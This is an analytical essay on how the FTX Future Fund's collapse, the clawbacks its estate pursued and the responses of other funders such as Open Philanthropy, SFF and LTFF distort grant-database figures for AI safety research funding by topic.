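The Fund's records show $250,000 for the inverse scaling contest in 2022 and nothing afterwards. That would almost certainly have been true even if FTX had stayed in business, because a contest ends after paying its winners, whereas a research group usually needs more money when its grant runs out. An analyst who attributed the whole 2023 fall in the topic's funding to the Fund's collapse would therefore overestimate how much funding the topic lost because of it.

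The MineRL BASALT contest is an exception because it was an annual event, and the 2022 contest was its second. Microsoft and OpenAI sponsored the first (*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, 2021), which had 358 participants. Philanthropic grant lists leave out company sponsorship, so in the Future Fund's data the contest's funding rises from nothing in 2021 to $155,000 in 2022, although the number of participants rose by only a quarter. The Fund might have paid for a third contest if it had survived.

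Money granted for a topic also did not necessarily go to the methods associated with it. The organisers of the MineRL BASALT competition wanted teams to use human feedback to improve agents on tasks that are hard to score, such as building a beautiful waterfall, but the winning team combined trained models with hand-written scripts. A team called KAIROS trained its agent using people's comparisons of videos. It finished ninth of the 11 teams on the published leaderboard, and the organisers gave it a separate research prize because its approach was close to what they had intended.

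For contests, the recorded amount can also be much larger than the prizes awarded. The $250,000 for inverse scaling would have covered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. McKenzie and colleagues received 99 submissions and found none good enough for a grand or second prize, mainly because the tasks did not show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. They awarded 11 third prizes, worth $55,000 in total. Using that figure would move inverse scaling below robustness, into last place.

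MineRL BASALT's prizes came to about $20,000, much less than the Fund's $155,000 grant. The rest of the grant may well have gone into running the contest, since the organisers needed people to give the agents feedback and compare thousands of pairs of videos. The contest also had other sponsors, so it is unclear how much of the prize money came from the Fund.

The inverse scaling contest also appears in two funders' records. The Inverse Scaling Prize team's original announcement names the Future Fund as the source of the prize pool. The later paper lists Open Philanthropy as a funder of the prize, and Open Philanthropy lists a $49,500 grant for it to FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. Open Philanthropy probably stepped in after the Future Fund collapsed. The two records add up to $299,500, more than five times what the winners received.

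The Future Fund would probably have run more prizes if it had survived. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in June that they had drafted several and that testing prizes was a priority for the rest of the year. These could have covered quite different topics, so the Fund's prize money for alignment might have stayed level in 2023 while its spending on robustness and inverse scaling fell to zero.

### How much 12 grants can show

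The clearest pattern is that, excluding Ought's grant, 82% of the sorted dollars were for five university researchers: Lionel Levine, Dragan, Sergey Levine, Recchia and Brown. The staff's only AI grant before the June update was far larger than any of theirs, so these five grants almost certainly came through the open call. Each applicant presumably proposed work close to their own expertise. The Fund's apparent preference for theory over deception could therefore be due to Lionel Levine asking for more money than Sergey Levine did.

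None of the 33 AI entries mentions interpretability, so a jump in recorded interpretability funding in 2022 would have to come from another funder or from grants outside the July copy. Some of the seven researchers without a named problem may still have worked on interpretability, and so may some of the people whose small grants are missing.

The list is too incomplete to show which topic received the most money. Supervision leads theory by only $3.6 million, and the topic of the staff-led AI grant of about $5 million is unknown. If that grant was for theory, learning human values or deception, that topic would overtake supervision, even with all of Ought's money counted under supervision.

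The July copy is also missing a large theory grant. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which introduced the Eliciting Latent Knowledge problem, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*, and later returned it. The money may have come through the Future Fund, which was part of the foundation. Adding it would raise theory from 19% to 29% of the total. Supervision would then remain the largest topic only if more than half of Ought's grant, about $2.7 million, counted as alignment research.

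Even a complete list with the same mix of grant sizes would give little information about small differences between topics, because the money is concentrated in a few grants. The effective number of grants, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is each grant's share of the money, measures this concentration. Twelve equal grants would score 12. The Future Fund's 12 score about 3.1, roughly the same as three equal grants. Without Ought, the remaining 11 score about 5.2.

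More recent funding rounds provide more data to sort by topic. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications in the first round of its Alignment Project. One round would still show only which projects the funder chose that year. The Future Fund's data are enough to identify the large grants that would distort a topic's funding trend in 2022, but too sparse to show whether the Fund favoured theory over learning human values, or whether its interest in either was growing.

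## Grants that were returned, never paid or left alone

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, some of the Future Fund's grantees had already spent their money, others still had it in the bank, and some were waiting to be paid. The Fund's lists don't distinguish between them. The FTX estate then spent years asking grantees for money back, so the amount a database shows for 2022 can differ a lot from what the recipient kept.

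### How a clawback works

A bankrupt company usually can't pay everyone it owes. US law therefore lets a trustee, who controls the company's assets, cancel some of the payments the company made before it failed and share the money among its creditors. FTX's new managers had these powers at first, and the FTX Recovery Trust later took over the lawsuits.

The US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 547* (2024) lets the trustee take back a payment made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing if it settled an existing debt, the company was insolvent, and the recipient got more than it would have received in a liquidation. For example, if a company owes two customers $100 each, has only $100 left, and gives it all to one of them a week before filing, the trustee can take that payment back. For FTX, the 90 days began on 13 August 2022.

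Most grants don't fit this rule, because a gift doesn't repay a debt. An instalment on a grant the Fund had already bound itself to pay might fit.

Gifts fall more naturally under the rule on fraudulent transfers in the US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*, which goes back two years from the filing. For FTX that means 11 November 2020, more than a year before the Future Fund launched. The trustee can use either of two arguments:

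- The company made the payment with the intention of hindering, delaying or defrauding its creditors.
- The company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment and was insolvent or in similar financial trouble. Nobody needs to have intended any harm.

The second argument is a serious problem for charities, since a donor normally gets little or nothing of financial value for a gift. In 1998 Congress barred trustees from using it against a gift to charity of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or against a larger one that fits the donor's usual giving. But the exemption covers only gifts by natural persons, not companies, and it doesn't block the first argument, about intent.

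The trustee can also try to recover donations under state law. *Enhancing the Estate*, a legal guide, notes that state time limits may be longer than the federal limit of two years. The extra time could matter for FTX's donations in 2018 and 2019, but all of the Future Fund's payments were already within the federal limit.

The trustee can pursue the first recipient of the money and anyone who later received it from them. Under section 550, which FindLaw reproduces, a later recipient has a defence if they gave something of value for the money, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment could be challenged. A researcher who received FTX money through another charity, and did the work that charity was paying for, might be able to use this defence. A charity that received a gift directly from FTX could not use it, and could keep money only to the extent that it had given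 FTX something of value in good faith.

Under the US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546*, the trustee generally has two years to sue from the "order for relief", the formal start of the case. In a voluntary bankruptcy like FTX's, that is the filing date, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*. The estate therefore had until 11 November 2024 to sue.

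### Why grants from all of 2022 were at risk

At least one published chart of AI safety funding uses an August cut-off for the Future Fund's grants. The two-year clawback rule covered every gift the Fund made, though the 90-day rule may make it look as if clawbacks were possible only from August. The Fund had agreed to all the grants in the July copy of its list before the 90 days began.

The estate's lawsuits also covered payments from the spring of 2022. On 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline, the estate sued Goodly Labs, a nonprofit that had received $500,000 on 8 March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October 2022. In February 2026, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware allowed most of the case to continue, including the claims about the March payment, in its *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*.

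Goodly argued that the money came from FTX's foundation, which was not one of the bankrupt companies. Chief Judge Karen Owens found that the trust had alleged enough to treat the foundation and the companies as one. The trust alleged that the same people controlled both, that customer deposits supplied most of the foundation's money, and that each payment to Goodly left the companies and passed through the foundation on the same day. If the trust proves this, other grantees paid in the same way would probably count as direct recipients too, and so could not use the defence available to later recipients.

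The judge also accepted that the donations could have been part of the fraud. The trust said they improved the public image of Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, which could have helped hide the missing deposits and attract investors whose money would fill the gap. This argument depends on what FTX's leaders intended, so it could apply to a grant for excellent alignment research as easily as to a wasteful one.

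The court dismissed the trust's claim that it would be unjust for Goodly to keep the money, because the trust had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud or did anything wrong. The fraudulent transfer claims went ahead because they don't require wrongdoing by the recipient. At this stage the court had to assume that the trust's factual allegations were true, so the ruling did not settle whether Goodly must repay.

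### Effective Ventures, GiveWell and Stanford

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, repaid $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The US charity paid about $22.5 million and the UK charity $4,246,503, according to documents quoted in a thread by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure.

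In return, the estate dropped its claims to about $2.7 million that FTX had given the US charity in 2018 and 2019. A commenter in the thread thought the estate would probably have lost a case over the 2018 payments, which were more than four years old when FTX failed. The same commenter thought the charity most likely repaid the 2022 money in full because it saw no viable defence.

Most of the US charity's money had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each was for LTFF and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate. None of these grants was for research on a named alignment problem, so the settlement doesn't directly affect the ranking of topics.

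However, LTFF may have passed some of its share on to alignment researchers. LTFF's database would list those grants as its own, and the repayment would not have changed them. In the settlement papers, the estate acknowledged that people who received money through the US charity might have extra defences, and that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it was worth.

Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying for the US settlement. A representative of Effective Ventures did not confirm this, but said that the charity had already secured the funding. The representative also said that it would not use new donations for the settlement, or money already given to specific projects, except money from FTX.

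The estate was willing to accept less when the money had passed through several organisations. New Venture Fund, a US charity, granted $1.5 million of FTX money to GiveWell, which recommends charities working mostly on global health. GiveWell sent the money on to its top charities in May 2022. The estate later proposed that New Venture Fund and GiveWell each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and the agreement protected the top charities from clawbacks.

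The top charities could therefore still spend the full $1.5 million, while the clawback left GiveWell with $625,000 less for other purposes in 2024. No record of the 2022 grant could show what GiveWell would otherwise have done with that money.

Stanford University also promised to return its FTX donations, worth more than $5.5 million. Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M* reports that they were largely for pandemic research, so returning them is unlikely to affect the alignment totals.

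### The lawsuit against Lightcone

Lightcone is the clearest example of a grantee that had to repay part of its grant money after spending it. The estate sued on 13 May 2024, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The Center for Applied Rationality was a defendant because it was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, the registered charity through which Lightcone operated.

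The complaint lists six transfers in 2022, three before 13 August (3 March, 8 July and 13 July) and three after (18 August, 20 September and 3 October). According to a news story archived by Longterm Wiki, the estate demanded about $5 million, which it said had helped buy a former hotel in Berkeley.

Habryka disputed this account. He said that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants, mostly for its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and had spent nearly all of it before FTX collapsed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had put up for the hotel purchase. Habryka said this money had never belonged to Lightcone and was still with the company handling the sale, which had not been able to reach anyone at FTX to return it.

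The Future Fund's June update mentions only $2 million for Lightcone, which is half of what Lightcone received and about what it eventually kept. Some of the gap between the June figure and the amount received must be due to timing, since most of the transfers came after June.

Before the lawsuit, Lightcone had offered to settle for about $700,000, which was most of its assets and cash reserves. The estate refused without making a counteroffer. In 2023, Lightcone had ignored some of the estate's messages on the advice of several lawyers, a decision Habryka later considered a mistake.

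Habryka thinks bankruptcy law is too harsh on nonprofits and suggested extending the 1998 exemption to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter pointed out that this would not have helped Lightcone if the estate could show intentional fraud, and worried that stronger protection would encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money to causes they liked once they saw bankruptcy coming. FTX's payments to Lightcone all came within about seven months, and FTX's customers received nothing in exchange.

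Lightcone eventually settled. In its 2024 fundraising post, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that it had returned around half of what the Future Fund gave it and spent the equivalent of another 15% on legal fees. If those percentages refer to the $4 million in grants, Lightcone repaid about $2 million, almost three times its original offer, and spent about $600,000 on legal fees.

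Most of the money for the settlement came from Jaan Tallinn and SFC, an organisation connected to SFF, which together provided $1.7 million. Part of this was an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF and similar programmes recommend that he give Lightcone until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. If SFF's public list shows the full recommendations, it will overstate the new money Lightcone receives by up to $1.29 million.

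### Who the estate left alone

The bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner in 2024 to review the investigations into FTX. Molly, writing for Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team, quotes the examiner's figures on charities: FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations, and the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court.

Effective Ventures presumably accounts for about 38% of the $70 million. The rest averages less than $1 million per nonprofit. The total cannot include Lightcone's repayment, because that came after a lawsuit.

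The $70 million also covers donations from across FTX's group of companies. The Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022, so the list of 1,200 almost certainly includes many donations from elsewhere in the group. Dividing $70 million by the Fund's total commitments would therefore not give the share of its grants that was returned.

The lawyers had started with the largest donations and worked down. They concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing because recovering them would probably cost more than it brought in, but they did not give a cut-off. Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money, though this does not show that any of them repaid. Even small grantees therefore could not assume that the estate would leave them alone.

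In the Future Fund's June tables, grants under $50,000 made up 45% of grants by number but only about 2% of the dollars. If the estate recovered none of these, nearly half of the Fund's grants would be unaffected by clawbacks, but almost all of the money would still be in question. A count of funded researchers is therefore probably less distorted by clawbacks than a dollar total is, provided the researchers were paid.

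The deadline for the estate to sue passed in November 2024, ending most of the remaining risk in the US. Grantees were generally safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. A letter from the estate did not extend it. Some grantees outside the US could still face claims under their own countries' laws, although suing abroad over a small grant would rarely make financial sense.

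Cases such as Goodly's can continue for years after the deadline, so the total repaid can still rise. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025) reports that the estate also opposed sending $650,000 of former employee Ross Rheingans-Yoo's bonus to Manifold for Charity, the organisation behind Manifund. FTX owed him this money for his work, so it does not belong in the clawback figures or the 2022 grant totals.

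The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify. The estate's request was for a subpoena, not repayment, and it does not show how much the Center spent or returned. The Center received at least $6.5 million, equal to about a third of the Future Fund's AI total in June, so assuming that it repaid everything or nothing could noticeably distort an estimate of what AI safety groups kept.

### Grants that never arrived

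Nobody has published a list of the many grants that the Future Fund promised but did not pay. Dates in the lawsuits give a little evidence about which grants were most likely to be affected. FTX's foundation was still paying grantees on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy, when Goodly received its second payment. So a one-off grant that the Fund approved in the spring had probably arrived. Grants approved in the autumn and later instalments of long grants were more at risk. This is a rough guide, because a university can take months to complete the paperwork for even a simple grant.

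The foundation had stopped operating, and grantees who were still waiting for promised money had little chance of collecting it from the estate. The two-year rule lets a trustee cancel obligations as well as payments, so the arguments for taking back a gift could also apply to a promise to make one.

An unpaid grant and a grant that was paid and later returned both leave a laboratory with no money from FTX, but they have different effects on alignment research. A laboratory that was never paid may not have hired anyone, while one that repaid its grant in 2024 may have had two years of research from the person it hired.

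### Money held back and money repaid

Some grantees stopped spending their money before the estate asked for it. ARC still had most of its $1.25 million grant when FTX collapsed. It wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set aside the full amount until it worked out how to return it responsibly, and by 2024 it had paid the money to the estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

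ARC said the decision was fairly easy because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had spent their grants, especially on projects they would not have started without FTX. Its statement gives no sign that the estate had threatened to sue, so this return is better described as voluntary than as a clawback.

Individuals faced the same choice with much smaller sums. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* discusses what to do with $6,000 left over from an FTX grant. Money like this could go unspent for a long time without the estate ever recovering it.

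The effects of caution and of repayment therefore fall in different years. If a grantee froze its money in November 2022, its research could have suffered in 2023, even if it later kept the whole grant. Lightcone, by contrast, did the work in 2022 and bore much of the financial cost later, when it had to pay lawyers and settle. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence, and that effort does not appear in any grant database.

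The amount of research lost to caution is hard to estimate. The $70 million in the examiner's report is money the estate recovered. That figure includes grants that had already paid for finished work and omits grants that people held for two years and then spent. There is also no public total for legal costs. Lightcone's were 15% of its grant, but most grantees were never sued, so applying that rate to the whole Fund would probably greatly overestimate the total.

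### What one row in a database can mean

The cases with public figures show how far apart the possible measures can be:

| Recipient | Received from FTX in 2022 | Spent on the intended work | Received minus repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | About $4M | Nearly all | About $2M |
| ARC | $1.25M | Little or none | Almost nothing |
| GiveWell, through New Venture Fund | $1.5M | $1.5M | $250,000 if both repaid the same amount |
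| Effective Ventures | $26.8M | Unknown | Nothing |
| Goodly Labs | $685,000 | Unknown | Undecided in February 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M | Unknown | Unknown |

The spending column is the better measure of what researchers did in 2022 and 2023. By that measure, Lightcone's grants count almost in full and ARC's hardly counts at all. The last column better shows how much FTX's money added to the field's resources in the end. For that purpose, Lightcone's legal costs must also be subtracted, which leaves about $1.4 million, or 35% of what it received.

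Adding up grants over several years also overstates a recipient's funding when a different donor helps repay one of them. A database could show about $4 million from FTX to Lightcone in 2022 and $1.7 million from Tallinn and SFC later, for a total of $5.7 million. But Lightcone returned about $2 million to the estate, so it had only $3.7 million from these donors for its work and its lawyers. The later gifts would look like growing support when their purpose was to help repay a grant Lightcone had already spent.

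Returned money can also change each alignment topic's share of the funding. None of the 12 grants sorted by topic appears in the settlements and suits above, but ARC's grant does. Theory has 29% of the money if an analyst counts ARC's grant, and 19% if the analyst excludes it because ARC returned it. Two analysts who agree on what counts as theory could therefore report different shares.

The identified alignment research grants, including ARC's, total about $10.6 million. The outcome is known only for ARC's 12%, nearly all of which was returned. No settlement is known for the other 88%, which is weak evidence that the recipients kept the money. Some may have repaid it quietly, since most of the estate's recoveries came without a lawsuit, and some may never have received the full amount. The recipients' own accounts would be the best place to check.

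It is difficult to estimate, even roughly, what share of the Future Fund's grants was returned or never paid. Effective Ventures, Lightcone and ARC together repaid about $30 million, or 19% of the $160 million the Fund had committed by September 2022. Some of the Effective Ventures money may have come from other parts of FTX, which would lower these three grantees' share, while repayments by other grantees would raise the overall figure. The share never paid is even less certain because there is no public total for unpaid grants.

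## How the collapse changed other funders' records

Other funders changed their own giving when the Future Fund arrived and again when it failed. Deleting the Fund's rows from a grant database removes all of its grants, including the unpaid and returned ones, but leaves those changes in the data, so it does not fully repair the 2022 break.

Take an invented topic that one established funder would support with $10 million every year if it were alone. In 2022 the Future Fund adds $6 million. Of this, $2 million is for projects the established funder would otherwise have paid for, so the established funder gives only $8 million. In 2023 it takes those projects back and also rescues $3 million worth of the Future Fund's other projects. In millions of dollars:

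| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established funder | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| Future Fund | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Without the Future Fund's row, the series runs 10, 8, 13. It falls by 20% and then rises by 63%, although the established funder's opinion of the topic never changed.

### Other funders' giving while the Fund was active

Beckstead and colleagues thought the best staff-led grants were mostly replaceable, and some of the open-call grants might also have found other funders. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes two gifts from October 2017, totaling $1,450,016, for a four-year project led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan. Counted from the gifts, the four years ended in autumn 2021, and in 2022 the Future Fund listed $600,000 for Levine and $800,000 for Dragan. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy could plausibly have renewed its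 support.

The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers weak evidence that it may have passed over some organisations in 2022 because they had other money. In 2021, SFF recommended $542,000 for Ought, $130,000 for AI Safety Camp and $200,000 for AI Safety Support. It recommended nothing for them in its 2022 rounds, when the Future Fund listed $5 million, $290,000 and $200,000 for them. The evidence is weak because more than half of the organisations and projects SFF supported in 2021 got nothing in its 2022 rounds.

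Open Philanthropy's totals don't suggest that it stepped back from long-term causes when FTX's money arrived. A commenter raised the question under *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (2022), a post by Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. Another commenter, Tyler Johnston, checked the grants database and saw no shift away from those causes. If anything, he thought, the opposite could be true in 2022. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's recommendations for all causes rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022, and that it significantly expanded its giving to long-term causes.

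A rising total does not rule out displacement. If the Future Fund paid for a project near the top of Open Philanthropy's list, Open Philanthropy could spend the money it saved on a project further down. Its total would stay the same while its mix of topics changed.

There is less evidence that other funders gave more because of the Future Fund. SFF recommended $400,000 for ALTER in the first half of 2022, the same year that the Future Fund listed $200,000 for a mathematician there. One funder's confidence may have encouraged the other, or each may have liked the work independently. Two funders can also react to the same event. ARC ran a contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge in early 2022. LTFF paid for a retreat for the winners that summer, and the Future Fund backed a separate student contest on the problem. ARC's contest may have drawn both funders to the problem.

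### Open Philanthropy's pause and its higher bar

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy was pausing most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It would honour existing commitments and still make some grants, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet a higher standard. He expected to ask many applicants to wait about a month, and to fund them within three months.

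The pause ended around the turn of the year, so some grants that Open Philanthropy would have made in late 2022 must carry 2023 dates. In a yearly chart, this delay lowers 2022 funding and raises 2023 funding, even for projects with no connection to FTX.

The higher bar had a longer effect. Karnofsky (2023) explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that his team had ranked nearly all the grants for long-term causes that Open Philanthropy made in the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders. They divided the ranking into tiers and estimated the cost of funding everything down to each tier. Grants in the top four tiers, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own dollars in that period, would still qualify. The fifth tier, another 30%, would qualify under some conditions, such as not taking too much staff time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single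 estimate was that 55% of the past giving would have met the new bar.

He nevertheless expected total giving to these causes to be flat or to rise, because so many good projects had lost their funding. This affects how to interpret grants sorted by topic. Suppose that Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to long-term causes in each of two similar periods, before and after the change. If it applied the new standard strictly to the same projects, about $45 million would have to go to other projects in the second period. The total would be unchanged, but a topic whose grants had mostly been in the lower tiers could lose nearly all its support. That loss would result from tougher competition and would not be evidence that the grantmakers thought less of the topic than before.

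Karnofsky also expected Open Philanthropy to end funding for more projects than usual, generally in a way that gave organisations time to plan. If it made a final grant to cover the transition, that grant would appear in the 2023 records as support for a topic that Open Philanthropy was partly leaving.

### The call for affected grantees

Soon after the collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its funding areas who had not received all their promised money, who wanted to set aside what they had received so they could return it, or who had lost out in some other way. It planned to judge them by the same standard as other applicants, while giving some weight to stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It also asked to hear from donors who might give more than $250,000 to help these grantees. Some replacement money may therefore have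 come from private donors who don't publish their grants.

A few of the resulting grants are clearly labelled. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland to study how neural networks generalise to cases outside their training data, and the grant description mentions the call for affected grantees. Goldstein is not among the recipients of the 12 Future Fund grants sorted by topic, so an analyst who relied on that sorting would treat this as entirely new money for his research.

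Open Philanthropy also recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. It recorded this as a single total under community growth, not AI, although some of the grantees had probably been working or studying in AI safety. Analysts can't divide the money by topic, and they will miss it if they filter the database for AI grants. Many other recipients from the programme have their own pages, but there is no public total for all of them.

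### SFF and LTFF after the collapse

In 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had given about 20 volunteers individual budgets, totalling about $4 million, for quick grants between its regular rounds, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. After the collapse, organisations wrote asking for quick decisions, and SFF advertised the programme with a combined budget of about $10 million. Recipients had to be charities or be hosted by one, so the programme did little for the many individuals with small Future Fund grants. Some of the extra budget may have been money that SFF would otherwise have given in its next regular round.

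The regular rounds listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) total about $19.4 million for 2021, $18.2 million for 2022 and $31.2 million for 2023, across all causes and donors. The total fell slightly in 2022, when the Future Fund was making grants, then rose 71% in 2023. Anyone who left out the Future Fund and looked only at SFF would see what would look like a sudden surge of interest in 2023.

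Some of that surge was probably unrelated to replacing FTX's money. SFF's largest recommendation in 2023 was $3,247,000 for the team at ARC that tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities. This looks more like growth in a new kind of work than a replacement for lost FTX funding. FAR AI's funding rose from $524,000 in 2022 to about $3.6 million in 2023, which could be growth, replacement or both.

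For LTFF, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, give the number of applications it received each month:

| Period | Average applications a month |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 35 |
| 2022 | 69 |
| Early to mid-2023 | 90 |

The collapse can't explain most of the increase in applications to LTFF. If LTFF had received only 35 applications a month until FTX failed, it would have needed about 280 a month for the rest of 2022 to reach the year's average, three times the 2023 rate. Demand must have risen while the Future Fund was still making grants. The Future Fund may have contributed to the rise by showing people that they could get grants for such work.

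LTFF raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for long-term causes. By its own ratings, 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have fallen below the new bar. In mid-2023 it also put on hold about 40% of the grants that cleared the bar, starting with the lowest-ranked. If the 2022 grants had a similar spread of ratings, LTFF would have paid only about 43% of them promptly under the mid-2023 rules.

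The fund was short of money by then. It had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July 2023, after spending about $1 million a month in the spring, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. In September it still expected to be about $450,000 a month short over the next six months. LTFF's grants for a topic could therefore have fallen in 2023 because the fund lacked money, even as more people than ever wanted to work on the topic.

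Bergal and colleagues cover 327 LTFF grants from January 2022 to April 2023, but the heading gives a total of $12.6 million and a single payout date, 1 April 2023. An analyst who copied that date would count all the grants from 2022, the Future Fund's year, in 2023.

### Alignment researchers with two funders

Three of the university researchers whom the Future Fund supported also appear in Open Philanthropy's records:

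| Researcher | Future Fund, 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine | $1,500,000 | $342,645 | $1,842,645 |
| Gabriel Recchia | $380,000 | $408,255 | $788,255 |
| Anca Dragan | $800,000 | $775,000 | $1,575,000 |

Open Philanthropy describes Levine's grant as support for his research on AI alignment and safety at Cornell, and does not mention FTX. Its grant probably came after the Future Fund's, because the Future Fund's staff had presented Levine in June 2022 as someone from outside the usual circles. If so, his recorded support fell by more than three-quarters from the first grant to the second, while Open Philanthropy's recorded funding for alignment theory rose by $342,645. If the Future Fund's grants are left out of the data, this large drop in support for Levine's group looks like new interest in alignment theory.

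Recchia's case is harder to find in the data because the recipient's name changes. The Future Fund listed him at Cambridge, while Open Philanthropy listed its two-year grant under Modulo Research. That grant was for work led by Recchia, including "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get good answers from a model that knows more than they do and experts then check the results. This is close to the work the Future Fund had paid for, but a program that matched grants by organisation would count the two grants as unrelated projects.

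If the Future Fund paid Recchia's first grant in full and he spent the money, both grants funded research and the total of $788,255 is correct. If it paid him nothing, he had only $408,255, and adding the two grants gives almost twice the true figure. In either case, if the second grant continued the first, counting them as two projects overstates the number of projects. The inverse scaling contest, which is also listed under both funders, has the same problem.

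Dragan's grants are the best example of why a second funder's entry may not show new interest. Open Philanthropy lists a $775,000 gift for her laboratory among its related grants. The gift is within $25,000 of the Future Fund's amount and could be a replacement for it, but Open Philanthropy had already supported her work in 2017. An analyst who started the series in 2021 would miss the earlier support and could mistake a returning funder for a new one.

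The same caution applies to funding for Vanessa Kosoy's work on the theory of learning agents. Bergal and colleagues report a $100,000 LTFF grant for half of her stipend over two years, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paying the other half. LTFF had made a similar grant in late 2020, before the Future Fund existed, so the later grant was not necessarily a replacement for Future Fund money.

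SFF recommended $358,000 for Ought in the first half of 2023, with Jaan Tallinn as the source, and the Future of Life Institute also describes a 2023 grant of $358,000 to Ought. These are probably two entries for the same money, so anyone who combined the lists would probably double-count it, recording $716,000 in new support for Ought just after its largest funder had disappeared.

### New funding bodies with old donors

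Several new sources of grants opened in 2023. Manifund began its regranting programme with about $2 million. Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants, through which it planned to give about $5 million, and received around 600 applications. The Foresight Institute started an AI safety fund of $1 million to $1.2 million, and Meta Charity Funders, a donors' group, expected to give between $500,000 and $1.5 million to projects that support other charities. Together they planned to give roughly $8.5 million to $9.7 million, about 6% of what the Future Fund had committed by September 2022.

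Databases list these as new funders, but much of their money came from existing donors. Tallinn was the main donor behind both SFF and Lightspeed. If he moved $300,000 for one topic from SFF to Lightspeed, SFF's recorded funding for that topic would fall and Lightspeed's would begin, even though he was still funding the same research. Grouping grants by original donor would avoid this mistake where the donor is public.

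A new funder can change which projects get support even when its money comes from an existing donor. Lightspeed and Manifund had their own evaluators and regrantors, who could choose people SFF would have passed over. But a topic counts as new only if nobody had funded it before, and Open Philanthropy and others were already funding interpretability before the first interpretability grant on Manifund's list.

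Established funders also passed money to one another. SFF recommended about $2.1 million for LTFF in 2021, nothing in 2022 and $692,000 in 2023. By LTFF's own figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of its funding in 2022, a little more than McAleese's estimate. Open Philanthropy and LTFF then began to separate. For six months from mid-2023, Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that small donors gave LTFF, up to $3.5 million, so an LTFF grant could still be mostly Open Philanthropy's money.

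Even matching grants by the recipient's legal name can misclassify them. SFF's $1,241,000 for the prediction market company Manifold Markets in 2023 went through Manifold for Charity, which also runs Manifund. Matched this way, the grant would look like money for Manifund's regranting.

### Share prices, public attention and a growing field

Other funders might have changed course in 2022 and 2023 even if FTX had survived. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. It had planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities that year, but reduced this to $350 million midway through the year, after share prices fell and well before FTX failed. In his November post, Karnofsky also gave the stock market and the growing number of people working on long-term causes as reasons to raise the bar for grants.

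The growth in Open Philanthropy's giving has another explanation. Berger wrote that its long-term cause areas had matured over several years and could now use more money well. On this view, many of the 2023 grants would have happened without the collapse, and it would be equally wrong to count them all as replacements or all as new interest.

Public attention to AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release can't have caused Open Philanthropy's pause, which began 20 days earlier, but it could easily explain some of the rise in LTFF's applications from 69 to 90 a month. The release and the collapse came within three weeks of each other, so the yearly totals can't show their effects separately.

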